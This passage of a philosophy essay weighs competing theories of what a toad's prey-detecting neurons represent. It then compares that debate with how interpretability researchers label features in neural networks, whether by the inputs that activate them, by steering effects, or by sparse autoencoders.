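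Neander's own test for which property is responsible points the same way. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes the test and applies it to the toad. When a passing worm makes the T5(2) cells fire, it does so because it is worm-like, rather than because it is a worm, if two things are true:

1. If the object had been worm-like but not a worm, the cells would still have fired.
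2. If it had been a worm but not worm-like, they would not have fired.

The toad's prey-detecting cells respond to cardboard strips moved lengthwise, although the strips aren't prey. They respond little, if at all, to a stunned worm that someone moves at right angles to its length, although the worm is prey. So the cells respond to shape and motion, and any other object with the same shape and motion as the strips would also trigger them.

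Withrington could reply that a cause can work through an intermediate step. Some thermostats respond to room temperature through a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. Bending the strip by hand could also trigger the thermostat, but it still responds to temperature. Neander needs to allow for such cases too, because a worm-like object affects the T5(2) cells only through its image on the retina, and a projector could produce the same image. She therefore can't reject "worm" merely because something else could have produced the same shape and motion.

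But the two cases differ. When a toad is free to move, its cells respond to an object's actual size even as its image grows or shrinks, so the toad's visual system tracks the object through changes in the image. It doesn't track worms in the same way through changes in how they look and move, since the cells stop firing when a worm is no longer worm-like. This gives Neander a reason to count the object's size and shape, but not its kind, among the things the cells respond to.

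Withrington's approach also makes content depend on facts the animal can't detect. He imagines a version of Pietroski's kimus that call to each other from red places, and says that if the places are red because a particular red grass grows there, the call means "red grass here". Kimus on a hill that was red for some other reason could have the same brains, behaviour and protection from predators, but their call would mean something else. Many philosophers accept that content depends partly on an animal's surroundings, but Withrington objected to Millikan partly because her contents go beyond what animals can recognise. The kimus couldn't tell red grass from red paint, just as frogs can't tell a fly from a suitable pellet.

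### Insects that turn red

If the toad's representation can stand for causes further back in the chain, it may also stand for food value. In Schulte's example, toads snap at insects only when potassium has turned the insects red, so a nutrient in the insects helps cause the snapping.

Schulte used the example against Neander's solution to the distality problem. As Garson explains it, Neander compares candidate contents by asking which one carries information about the other. A worm-shaped image on the retina carries information about the worm that caused it, but the worm carries none about the image, so the content is the worm. In Schulte's example, the insect's redness carries information about the potassium that caused it, but not the other way round. By the same rule, the toad represents the insect as rich in potassium, a hidden nutritional property of the kind Neander wanted to exclude.

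The example is also a problem for Withrington. Potassium makes these insects worth catching and causes the colour that makes the toad snap. It therefore seems to be the most important condition that is also a normal cause, so the toad would represent a nutritional property after all.

Something similar may be true of real toads. A worm crawls with its muscles, and the protein in those muscles is part of what makes it worth eating. If being a worm counts as a cause of the firing because a worm's body produces the right motion, the protein seems to count too. Withrington could reply that the protein moves the worm because it is muscle, not because it nourishes toads, since a worm that toads couldn't digest would crawl the same way. But a motorised rubber worm could crawl that way too, so the test that rules out food value as a cause would also rule out being a worm.

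Schulte's own solution is to prefer the more immediate cause. The redness comes after the potassium in the causal chain, so the toad represents something red. For ordinary prey, this *immediacy condition* favours shape and motion over being a worm. But on its own the condition would favour the retinal image even more, so Schulte adds two others.

Schulte's first condition is that the state must come from a constancy mechanism, which gives the same response to an object despite changes in the image, as the toad's cells do when the image changes in size. An object of the right sort was always present when the cells fired, but no single image was. Balthazar points out that this works only if the toad's ancestors encountered such varied images, but they must have if they hunted at different distances. Someone could still propose that the content is a long list of images joined by "or". Schulte's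 other condition excludes this by selecting the most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one.

Garson thinks the preference for natural causes is ad hoc. He finds the immediacy condition plausible, but not as part of an answer to the distality problem. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms are mistaken.

If Garson is right that the potassium case is about properties and not about distality, this may help Neander. She would need her rule about information only to choose between objects, such as the insect and the retinal image. To choose between properties of the insect, she could use her test for which property is responsible for the toad's response. The toad would snap at an insect painted red even if it contained no potassium, and would ignore a potassium-rich insect that had stayed brown. By this test, the toad represents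 redness, and Neander doesn't need a separate immediacy condition. But she has to deny that an animal can respond to one property of an object by responding to another of its properties, and Withrington's theory depends on saying that it can.

Garson prefers Dretske's 1986 solution to the distality problem. Suppose that a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound, and can also learn to detect them by smell. No fixed list of sensory stimuli covers everything that could trigger its rattlesnake state over its lifetime, but the state is about snakes throughout. Garson uses this argument only to rule out things like retinal images as what the state represents. If we extended it to the properties of the toad's prey, it would count against "worm-like", because toads fed by hand start to hunt the hand. Ewert suspects that such training broadens what the T5(2) cells respond to. But the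 argument wouldn't favour "prey animal" either, because a hand that brings mealworms is connected with food, as a worm is, but isn't prey.

### Building the content from a natural kind

Martínez proposes that a representation stands for the natural kind that holds the detectable and useful properties together, rather than for either set of properties. In his example of the creature that grabs orange, round things, the mechanism could evolve only because orange, round things were often nutritious. These properties went together because peaches produce more peaches, so on his view the creature represents a peach.

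He bases this on the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds as *homeostatic property clusters*. These are groups of properties that often occur together because some of them help to maintain the others, or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. Martínez's procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the detectable and useful properties whose frequent occurrence together explains why the animal's mechanism evolved.
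2. Find the mechanism in the environment that keeps them together, which in this case is probably the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps together with them, such as having a certain kind of DNA.

The second step could select too broad a mechanism. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis holds, that system would connect peaches with the iron and nickel in the Earth's core. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster of properties is contained in every other candidate's cluster. His theory allows for misrepresentation, because a cardboard orange would turn on the creature's mechanism without being a peach.

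This defence of the middle answer is better than Withrington's in one respect, because it doesn't need the claim that being a worm makes the cells fire. A worm's shape, motion and food value all belong to the cluster. Martínez argues that a content attribution should briefly explain why a representation exists, and that "peach" summarises why the useful and detectable properties kept appearing together.

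Artiga raises two objections. First, the creature's mechanism also has the function of indicating patterns of light on its retina, and nothing in the procedure excludes these patterns from the cluster. Second, some things that animals represent, such as redness, may not be homeostatic property clusters. Martínez would have to show that they are, or accept a different theory of content for them.

Toads raise a further difficulty because they eat worms as well as beetles. Worms and beetles reproduce separately, so no single process of reproduction covers both. They do share an ancestor, but the smallest branch of the animal family tree that includes both also includes crabs and squid. Martínez would need some other mechanism to get a cluster that resembles a toad's prey.

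### The property that explains the others

Artiga keeps the idea that the relations between the properties matter, but appeals to explanation instead of clusters. He first uses Millikan's method to find all the properties that explain how the consumer succeeded in the past. The content is then whichever of these properties best explains why the others tend to occur together.

His main example is the dragonfly. Certain neurons fire when a small target, covering about 1–2° of the dragonfly's visual field, moves in a particular direction. They steer the dragonfly towards the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes, the candidates for what the neurons represent include being a mosquito, being small, flying, being nutritious and not being poisonous. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, has wings and is nutritious,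 but being small doesn't explain being nutritious, or the reverse. Being a mosquito explains the most, so the dragonfly represents a mosquito.

The theory also works when there is no cluster of properties. If redness is the only property that explains the consumer's success, the state represents redness. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and Artiga argues that they represent H₂O, because being H₂O explains why water is liquid, evaporates and cools things.

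It is less clear that "mosquito" belongs on the list of candidates. By Millikan's method, a property belongs there only if we have to mention it to explain the dragonfly's success. If the explanation is that the target was small enough to catch and good to eat, we may not need to add that it was a mosquito. The same reasoning led Millikan from "edible bug" to "frog food". Artiga replies that some genuine causal explanations include the kind of animal. This is true, but Millikan's method uses the least detailed explanation available, so his theory needs that explanation to include the kind of animal.

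Artiga also argues that the contents he proposes help to explain behaviour. On his account, toads snap at pieces of cardboard because they falsely represent that a fly is there. But "worm-like" explains this at least as well. It also explains why toads snap at a strip of cardboard when it moves lengthwise but not when it moves sideways, whereas "fly" or "worm" explains this only if we add which features the toad uses to recognise its prey. Artiga's content better explains why the toad can swallow and digest what it catches.

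Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain anything about the aphids, so no single property does best, and Artiga accepts that the content is "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on. He thinks "bug" is a reasonable approximation in English. This list doesn't bring back the disjunction problem, because every item on it fed the dragonfly's ancestors, and pellets still count as errors. But Schulte's preference for the least disjunctive candidate would count against such a list, and in the toad's case both "worm-like" and "food" are simpler. Worms, beetles and woodlice, unlike most other animals, are on the toad's list because they have the right shape and motion to trigger its prey detector and are good for it to eat.

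## Must there be a single right answer?

Each answer so far assigns a single content to the toad's state, and each has a problem that another avoids. Some philosophers do not choose among these contents. Nicholas Agar combines them into one, Collier gives the state two, and Bergman accepts that the content of such simple states is indeterminate.

### One content with two parts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agar proposed in 1993 that the frog represents "small, dark, moving food". He wanted the content to include every property that helped cause the detector to be selected. The equivalent for the toad is "worm-like food", and a representation with this content is correct only if the object is both worm-like and food.

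| The T5(2) cells fire at | "Worm-like" | "Food" | "Worm-like food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a crawling worm | correct | correct | correct |
| cardboard moved lengthwise | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| a still worm, when the toad moves its head | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| a stunned cricket moved sideways, in a brain-damaged toad | mistaken | correct | mistaken |

The combined content is mistaken whenever either part is. In everyday life, this makes it almost the same as "food". The invented toad that met 100 objects fired at 50 worm-like things, of which 45 were prey, so its state would be correct 45 of those 50 times on either content. The two contents differ in accuracy only when the cells fire at food that isn't worm-like.

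Agar's proposal has the advantage of not treating one cause of the detector's success as more important than another. But besides worm-like shape and food value, it also mattered that the prey was healthy, was within reach and cast a suitable image on the retina. If the content has to include everything that mattered, it should include these too, so Agar needs a reason to stop at two properties, just as Millikan needs a reason to stop at food.

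Neander would accept the first half of the content and reject the second, because the cells aren't sensitive to food value. The combination partly answers her complaint that the toad's visual system would represent an object as food without ever representing its visible features, but nothing in Ewert's circuit leads from representing those features to representing food.

There is also a practical drawback. The cases of the cardboard and the sideways cricket both count as mistakes, but for opposite reasons, so anyone who wanted to know what had gone wrong would have to separate the content into its parts again.

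### Two contents for two jobs

On Collier's view, the firing of the T5(2) cells has two separate contents, "worm-like" and "prey", because scientists need each for a different kind of explanation. When the cells respond to the cardboard, their firing therefore represents it correctly as worm-like and incorrectly as prey.

The kinds of explanation come from David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information:

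- The *implementational* level describes the physical parts. In the toad, these are the retinal, pretectal and tectal cells and their connections.
- The *algorithmic* level describes the steps that turn input into output. The toad's circuit measures an object's extent along and across its direction of movement, and sets one against the other.
- The *computational* level describes the problem that the system solves and why it works as it does. The toad's problem is to catch prey.

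"Worm-like" belongs to the algorithmic level and "prey" to the computational level. Collier argues that only the second fully explains behaviour. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we say they did it because they thought it would rain, not just because they saw the needle move. Like Price, Collier thinks the content should show why the behaviour was appropriate.

Representation takes more than behaviour that happens to be appropriate. Collier imagines toads that live surrounded by prey and flick out their tongues at random. Their behaviour suits their surroundings, but we wouldn't say that they represent prey. Real toads differ because their T5(2) cells have the function of firing when prey is there and not firing when it isn't, even if they do this imperfectly.

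Neander can accept almost all of this. When she explains how toads get fed, she already includes the fact that worm-like things are often nourishing, but she treats it as a fact about the toad's surroundings and not as part of the representation's content. Collier calls her theory's inability to explain behaviour fully an irreparable flaw, but this is true only if content alone must explain the behaviour.

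### Information without causation

Collier changes Neander's account of information so that the content can include "prey". For Neander, a state carries information about what caused it. Collier requires only that the state change the probability of what it carries information about. In this sense, a barometer reading carries information about a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading; falling air pressure causes both.

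On Collier's theory, a state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of making it covary with C. The amount of information that firing carries about prey is

log₂ [P(prey given firing) / P(prey)],

measured in bits. (Collier's text has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, but the standard measure doesn't.) For the invented toad, the chance that an object is prey is 0.45, and it rises to 0.9 when the cells fire. The firing therefore carries log₂(0.9/0.45) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit about prey. The chance that an object is worm-like rises from 0.5 to 1, which is also 1 bit.

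The two amounts are equal even though the firing is a perfect guide to shape and an imperfect guide to prey. This is because the formula measures how much the firing raises each probability, and the firing doubles both. The result suits Collier, who doesn't want to rank the two contents.

Better detectors take more resources to build and run, so natural selection doesn't simply favour the toad whose cells carry the most information about prey. Collier argues that it favours a detector accurate enough for hunting to bring a net benefit. In the invented case, a catch scores +10 and a wasted snap −1, so snapping is beneficial on average whenever the chance of prey is above 1 in 11. A detector far less accurate than this toad's could still have helped it survive.

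Collier argues that the theory gives the toad's state two separate contents, not the single content "worm-like or prey". The argument uses another imaginary toad, in a habitat where all prey is brown and nothing else is. This toad's cells respond to brown things, and it catches exactly as much prey as an ordinary toad. If brown-detecting cells take more energy to maintain, the ordinary toad will still be fitter. So tracking prey and tracking it by its shape contribute separately to fitness, and Collier concludes that each gives the state its own content.

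It is harder to see why there should be only two right answers. The chance that an object is *healthy* prey rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the invented toad's cells fire, which is again 1 bit of information. Collier excludes "brown" on the grounds that cells tracking brown things that weren't prey would not have survived selection. But cells tracking prey that made toads ill might not have survived either, so this argument does not exclude "healthy".

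In general, Collier holds that only contents no biologist would use, such as "worm-like thing or four-sided triangle", are worth excluding. This standard doesn't exclude "healthy prey", which someone studying parasites might well use. It also makes which contents remain depend on what biologists find interesting, unless the theory can exclude the unwanted ones without mentioning biologists.

Human colour vision raises a different problem. One hypothesis is that our primate ancestors evolved it to find ripe fruit. If so, the cells in our brains that respond to red might represent ripe fruit as well as red, which Collier agrees is hard to believe. Collier replies that the toad's T5(2) cells feed directly into the systems that control prey-catching, while we use information about red for many purposes. Functions can also change, as when feathers that first kept birds warm came to be used for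 flight. This is a reasonable reply for modern humans. But if the hypothesis is true, it seems to imply that some early primates had cells that did represent ripe fruit, and that these cells were much the same as ours.

In 1997, Mark Rowlands proposed that the toad's detection mechanism represents something worm-like, while the whole toad represents prey. Collier adapts this proposal but thinks a single representation can have both contents, and compares it to the word "some". "Some of the guests came" means that at least one came, and usually also suggests that not all did. But a speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction, so many philosophers of language treat "not all" as something the speaker implies, not as part of what the word means. The comparison may therefore support Neander's view more than Collier's.

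### Accepting indeterminacy

Bergman goes further and argues that a theory should not have to pick one content for a state as simple as the frog's. Others had accepted indeterminate content in simple cases before him, including Daniel Dennett and Papineau, according to the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

His main argument is that philosophers disagree even about which content a good theory should give the frog's state. Some want content to make sense of behaviour, while others want it to match what the animal can tell apart. He thinks the best explanation is that both groups have noticed something real. The state is subject to several norms, each set by a different part of what made the frog's ancestors successful, and our ordinary notion of content doesn't single one out. He argues that we can say the state has all of these contents without losing any explanatory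 power.

Disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence that a question has no single answer, since they disagree about most things. Neander could also reply that she wants the notion of content that explains how perception works, not the ordinary one. The explanatory notion may well be determinate even if the ordinary one isn't.

Bergman originally supported his view by comparing it with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but "bald" is still a useful word because only a limited range of cutoffs is reasonable. Likewise, the frog's state might represent a fly or a small, dark, moving thing, but nobody thinks it represents a distant helicopter. He imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". The frog could still decide what to do.

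He noted some differences between the two cases even then. Anyone bald by a strict standard is also bald by a looser one, but the candidate contents for the frog or toad aren't ordered this way. Cardboard can be worm-like without being food, and the sideways cricket is food but isn't worm-like.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, largely gives up the comparison with vagueness. If "tall" were indeterminate in the same way as the frog's state, it would have a list of precise contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm" and "at least 180 cm". His definition requires the list itself to be exact, but there is no sharp line between the cutoffs that belong on it and those that don't. Making the list indeterminate doesn't help, because a state that qualified for both the list "P, Q" and the list "Q, R" would simply have the contents P, Q and R. He concludes that vagueness is probably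 something else, and that he has to defend his view without the comparison.

### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

In place of the comparison, Bergman proposes judging indeterminate theories by two tests that apply to any theory of content.

*Theoretical adequacy* requires a state's content to allow for error, make sense of behaviour and capture what the state carries information about. Bergman thinks several contents can do this together, like the pieces of a mosaic. "Insect" makes better sense of the frog's snap, while "speck" better describes what its state indicates. The state can then be wrong to some degree, or in some respects but not others. For example, it may be right about the speck and wrong about the insect.

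This conflicts with our usual view that a representation is simply true or false. Bergman suggests separating correctness from truth, perhaps because only language-like representations can be true, but he admits that he would then have to explain how we manage to call sentences true.

*Extensional adequacy* requires a theory to account for the contents that people actually ascribe. A theory that allows indeterminate content can explain why people ascribe different contents to the frog, but it also has to explain why each scientist usually ascribes just one. Bergman borrows Egan's idea that researchers choose whichever content suits what they are explaining. Unlike Egan, he thinks that facts about the animal determine which contents they can choose from.

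The basic theory that Bergman tests counts "image on the retina" among the possible contents, which is a problem for the theory because almost nobody would ascribe that content. He leaves open whether to accept this result or adopt a theory that allows fewer contents. So accepting horizontal indeterminacy doesn't remove the distality problem.

### Why beliefs might escape

If the same reasoning made human beliefs indeterminate, most philosophers would reject it. Bergman argues that it doesn't, because beliefs take part in inference and the frog's state hardly does. His argument has two halves:

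1. Many different cues can lead to the same belief, and learning can change which ones do. No single trigger is therefore available to be its content.
2. A belief can combine with other beliefs and desires to produce many different actions. No single action's benefit condition can be its content either.

The remaining condition helps with anything the person uses the belief to do. For the belief that there is milk in the fridge, that condition is milk actually being in the fridge, which helps whether the person wants to drink it or throw it away.

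To illustrate the first half, Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark, moving things when they follow the pop of a BB gun. If its state represented small, dark, moving things, the frog would have learned to miss things it used to detect correctly. It seems more accurate to say that the frog has become better at detecting flies or food. But the content might instead change as the frog learns, a possibility Bergman credits to Schulte.

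Real toads fall somewhere between this frog and the simple one, since Ewert's toads learned to hunt a hand that fed them. If Bergman is right, this kind of learning should make it harder to identify the content of the toad's state with a fixed trigger, but it doesn't give that state the many uses of a belief.

In the later paper, Bergman acknowledges another problem for the argument. Martínez points out that people can have beliefs that none of their ancestors could have acted on successfully, such as a belief that there was food inside a volcano during an eruption, so past successes may not determine what such a belief represents. Bergman is optimistic that a theory can deal with these cases but doesn't show how.

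### What a scientist would lose

Neander accepts that a state can have more than one content, since she allows that the firing that represents the object may also be an instruction to turn. But she wants a single answer about what the toad perceives, because an explanation of recognition has to specify what the toad recognises the object as.

Ewert's work on brain damage shows why "worm-like" must be one of the answers. If the content is "worm-like", damaging the pretectum caused a new kind of error, because it made the T5(2) cells fire strongly at antiworms. If the content is only "prey", firing at cardboard was already an error, and the damage just made the cells fire at more of it. On that reading, if Ewert had used live worms moved sideways, the damaged toad would seem to have become better at detecting prey.

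But this researcher doesn't need to reject "prey" as a second answer. An ecologist studying how much effort toads waste might prefer to say that the invented toad was wrong 5 times out of 50, while a physiologist would say that it made no errors. They don't contradict each other if each says which content they mean. If both answers are right, scientists lose only the ability to say simply whether the toad was wrong about the cardboard.

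Giving up content altogether would be a greater loss, because a scientist could no longer say that the damaged circuit misrepresented an antiworm as worm-like, only that it was malfunctioning.

Having too many contents would also be a problem. If "healthy prey", "reachable prey" and "image on the retina" all count, many ordinary firings will be correct on some contents and mistaken on others, and we learn little from calling one an error unless we know which content is meant. Collier and Bergman can accept more than one right answer, but they still need a principled limit on the number. Neander requires the cells to be causally sensitive to what they represent, which provides much of that limit but also excludes "prey".

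## How do interpretability researchers name the features of a network?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside artificial neural networks. Like Ewert, they have to name internal units that they know mainly by what sets them off. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons so that the network makes smaller errors, and nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Most of the studies below concern language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

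### What counts as a feature?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a component inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle, a neuron or other unit inside a trained network that researchers treat as representing something. A *feature label* is the researchers' short description of what a feature represents.

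Some features may have no good label. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the units of a network's representations that can't be broken down into simpler independent ones, and they warn that these units need not match any human concept.

Neurons are the simplest candidates for features, but Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not natural units for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

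Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that learn to rewrite the activity x at some point in a model as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a vector, or fixed list of numbers, and b is a constant. Each a measures how active one feature is, and almost all of them are zero for any one token. One set of weights determines when a feature is active, and a separate set, the vector d, determines what it adds to the model's activity, just as neurons in a language model have separate incoming and outgoing weights. A feature's trigger can therefore be quite different from its effect, and researchers can label either.

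### Labels from activating inputs

The older method, as described in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), is to find what activates a neuron most strongly, either by searching a collection of inputs or by generating an artificial image. The paper compares the assumption behind this method with the idea in neuroscience of a "gnostic cell", which fires only for something very specific, such as one's grandmother. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

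In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. If the photographs that most excite such a neuron all show tyres, the neuron could be responding to tyres or to curved edges. So the researchers also drew curves with different radii and orientations and measured the neurons' responses to them, much as Ewert did with his cardboard strips.

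This is too slow for a model with millions of features, so researchers now have language models do most of the work:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Select the passages with the highest activations, sometimes with a few weaker ones.
3. Give these passages to an "explainer" model, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
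4. Score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activation on new text.

Researchers score labels in several ways. In simulation, a model that has only the label predicts the activation at each token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values. In detection, the model judges only whether the feature will fire somewhere in a passage. Researchers can also have a model write new texts that fit the label and check whether those texts activate the feature.

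Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used all three on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. A judge model given the descriptions could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

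Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose we scored "prey" as a label for the T5(2) cells of the invented toad that met 100 objects. It would correctly predict the cells' response to 95 of them, failing only on the five worm-like scraps. "Worm-like" would be correct for all 100. But if the test included no scraps, both labels would get a perfect score. To choose between them, a researcher needs cases that have one property but not the other, and ordinary text may contain few of these.

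### Labels from effects

The other method is to change a feature's activity and describe what the network does differently. Researchers call this *steering* when they use it to push the output towards some topic.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the model's output. In TokenChange, they run the model on 32 random prompts, then fix the feature at a high activation and run the same prompts again. They list the tokens whose scores changed most, and an explainer model turns the list into a label. VocabProj, which takes less compute, starts with the vector that the feature adds and applies the model's own final step, which converts vectors into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It therefore predicts the feature's direct effect from the weights,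 without the intervention that TokenChange uses to measure an effect.

In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a label based on the inputs that activate it would mention such competition. But the feature also makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

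Effect labels depend on how researchers intervene. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, records how the model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In about 4% of cases the reply named someone or something other than an AI, and for one neuron it was "I am a smallpox virus". Another model labelled all the replies. This result is not enough to conclude that the neuron represents smallpox, because the website's makers used a single prompt and pushed the neurons hard. Ewert's electrical stimulation had a similar drawback, because a strong artificial push may not have the same effect as the cell's normal activity.

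### What neither label describes

Labels from activating inputs describe a feature's trigger, and labels from steering describe its effect on the output. Neither describes the benefit condition, which is what must be true for the feature's activity to benefit the system. For a language model, the benefit would presumably be better predictions, since training strengthens whatever reduces the model's errors. A feature that promotes the word "hair" improves a prediction only if something like "hair" comes next. Neither finding the passages that activate the feature nor steering the model to write about hair establishes this.

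To find the benefit condition, researchers would have to switch the feature off, compare the model's errors with and without it, and describe the cases in which it helped. Tigges and colleagues did part of this when they switched neurons off, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the label alone. When the neurons were firing strongly, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. Their score therefore reflects how much a neuron's activity matters, but the simulation still predicts when the neuron fires rather than when its firing helps.

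### How often the labels agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a test for each kind of label. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first set activates the feature more on average. For the output test, they generate text while steering the model with the feature, then do the same with each of two other features chosen at random. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of text matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

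They applied these tests to more than 12,000 features from four language models. Labels based on activating inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on effects usually did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15–30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Even so, the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) and 45–50% of the time for features inside the layers that contain the neurons.

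The researchers also compared labels by hand for 100 features, using labels from activating inputs and from VocabProj.

| How the two labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They described different aspects that made sense together, as with "trade war" | 23% |
| The effect label was a broader version of the trigger label | 23% |
| They had no clear connection | 13% |

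Among descriptions that had passed both tests, the two labels were substantially the same less than half the time, but they were plainly unrelated in only about one case in eight. These figures probably overstate the agreement among features in general, because the comparison excluded descriptions that failed either test.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the relationship without asking a model to write labels. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most, as VocabProj does, and then calculated two scores:

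- The *input score* is the fraction of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on its list.
- The *output score* measures how likely and how highly ranked the best token on the list becomes when the researchers strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

They scored 100 features from every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Few features scored high on both.

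A feature can have a describable trigger even if its input score is low. One late feature promotes the word "hair" but has an input score of zero, which means only that it is most active on other words. We would expect this in a network that predicts what comes next, because the words that make "hair" likely tend to come before it.

An early feature with an input score of 0.82 shows the opposite pattern. It is active on the word "primary", and its vector also points to "primary", but amplifying it mostly produced other words. Moderate amplification produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong amplification produced "school" over and over, with only an occasional "primary", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. So the trigger label "the word 'primary'" helps explain the effect, although someone who saw only the output would probably have labelled the feature "schools".

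A feature's effects are a better guide to its usefulness for steering than what activates it. On a standard set of tests, Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another by discarding features with low output scores. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to lower scores that other researchers had published for the same method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour isn't the best way to produce that behaviour.

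A label that predicts a feature's activation well may be no more likely to describe the feature's effect well. Arad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues in which scores for predicting activation had a weak negative correlation with a score based on interventions.

### Where trigger labels fail

Trigger labels can also misdescribe the triggers themselves. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the description of a feature in the language model BERT could change depending on which collection of texts they searched. A feature may seem to be about a single topic just because the collection contains nothing else that would activate it strongly.

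Researchers call a feature "dead" when no text in the collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of features were dead in some sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. For 1,850 of these features, they wrote new prompts using the effect labels and the tokens behind them. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream and 9% of those from inside the layers. In most of the successful cases, a single suitable token at the start of a text was enough to activate a feature for which the usual method had found no trigger.

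Labels can also fit the strongest activations and miss the weaker ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who used the label "*Titanic*" to predict every activation would often be wrong. Tigges and colleagues found more generally that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe the firing and the more the model depends on it.

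That is reassuring only if the weak activations don't matter much. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. But they tested only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeats the measurement on 23. To keep the rise in error to 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token, and the smallest 37.9%. In those models, more of the activity that matters may lie in the range where labels are less precise.

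Another objection concerns the texts on which researchers test their labels. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous author testingthewaters points out that people took up interpretability research partly to explain and predict problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. If that is the aim, a label's accuracy on ordinary text is limited evidence of its usefulness. Similarly, "catches prey" would have described almost everything a naturalist saw toads do in the wild, and the label's limits became clear only when experimenters showed toads pieces of cardboard.

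### Can one label be right?

No single short label can be right for a neuron that does several unrelated jobs, and researchers used to think most neurons were like this. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. More recent estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", so one neuron may still need two labels. In the open model Qwen3-32B, however, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

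These percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata admits both points and regards the figures as a rough guide. According to the essay, many neurons appear to mix jobs because they branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is understandable, but a label based on any one of the three would miss the other two.

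Some neurons seem to have no consistent meaning only because researchers have labelled them by what triggers them instead of by what they help the network predict. The *Titanic* neuron also fired in places that seemed to have nothing to do with ships. In many of these, the next word was "boat", but the labelling tool used only the words that came before.

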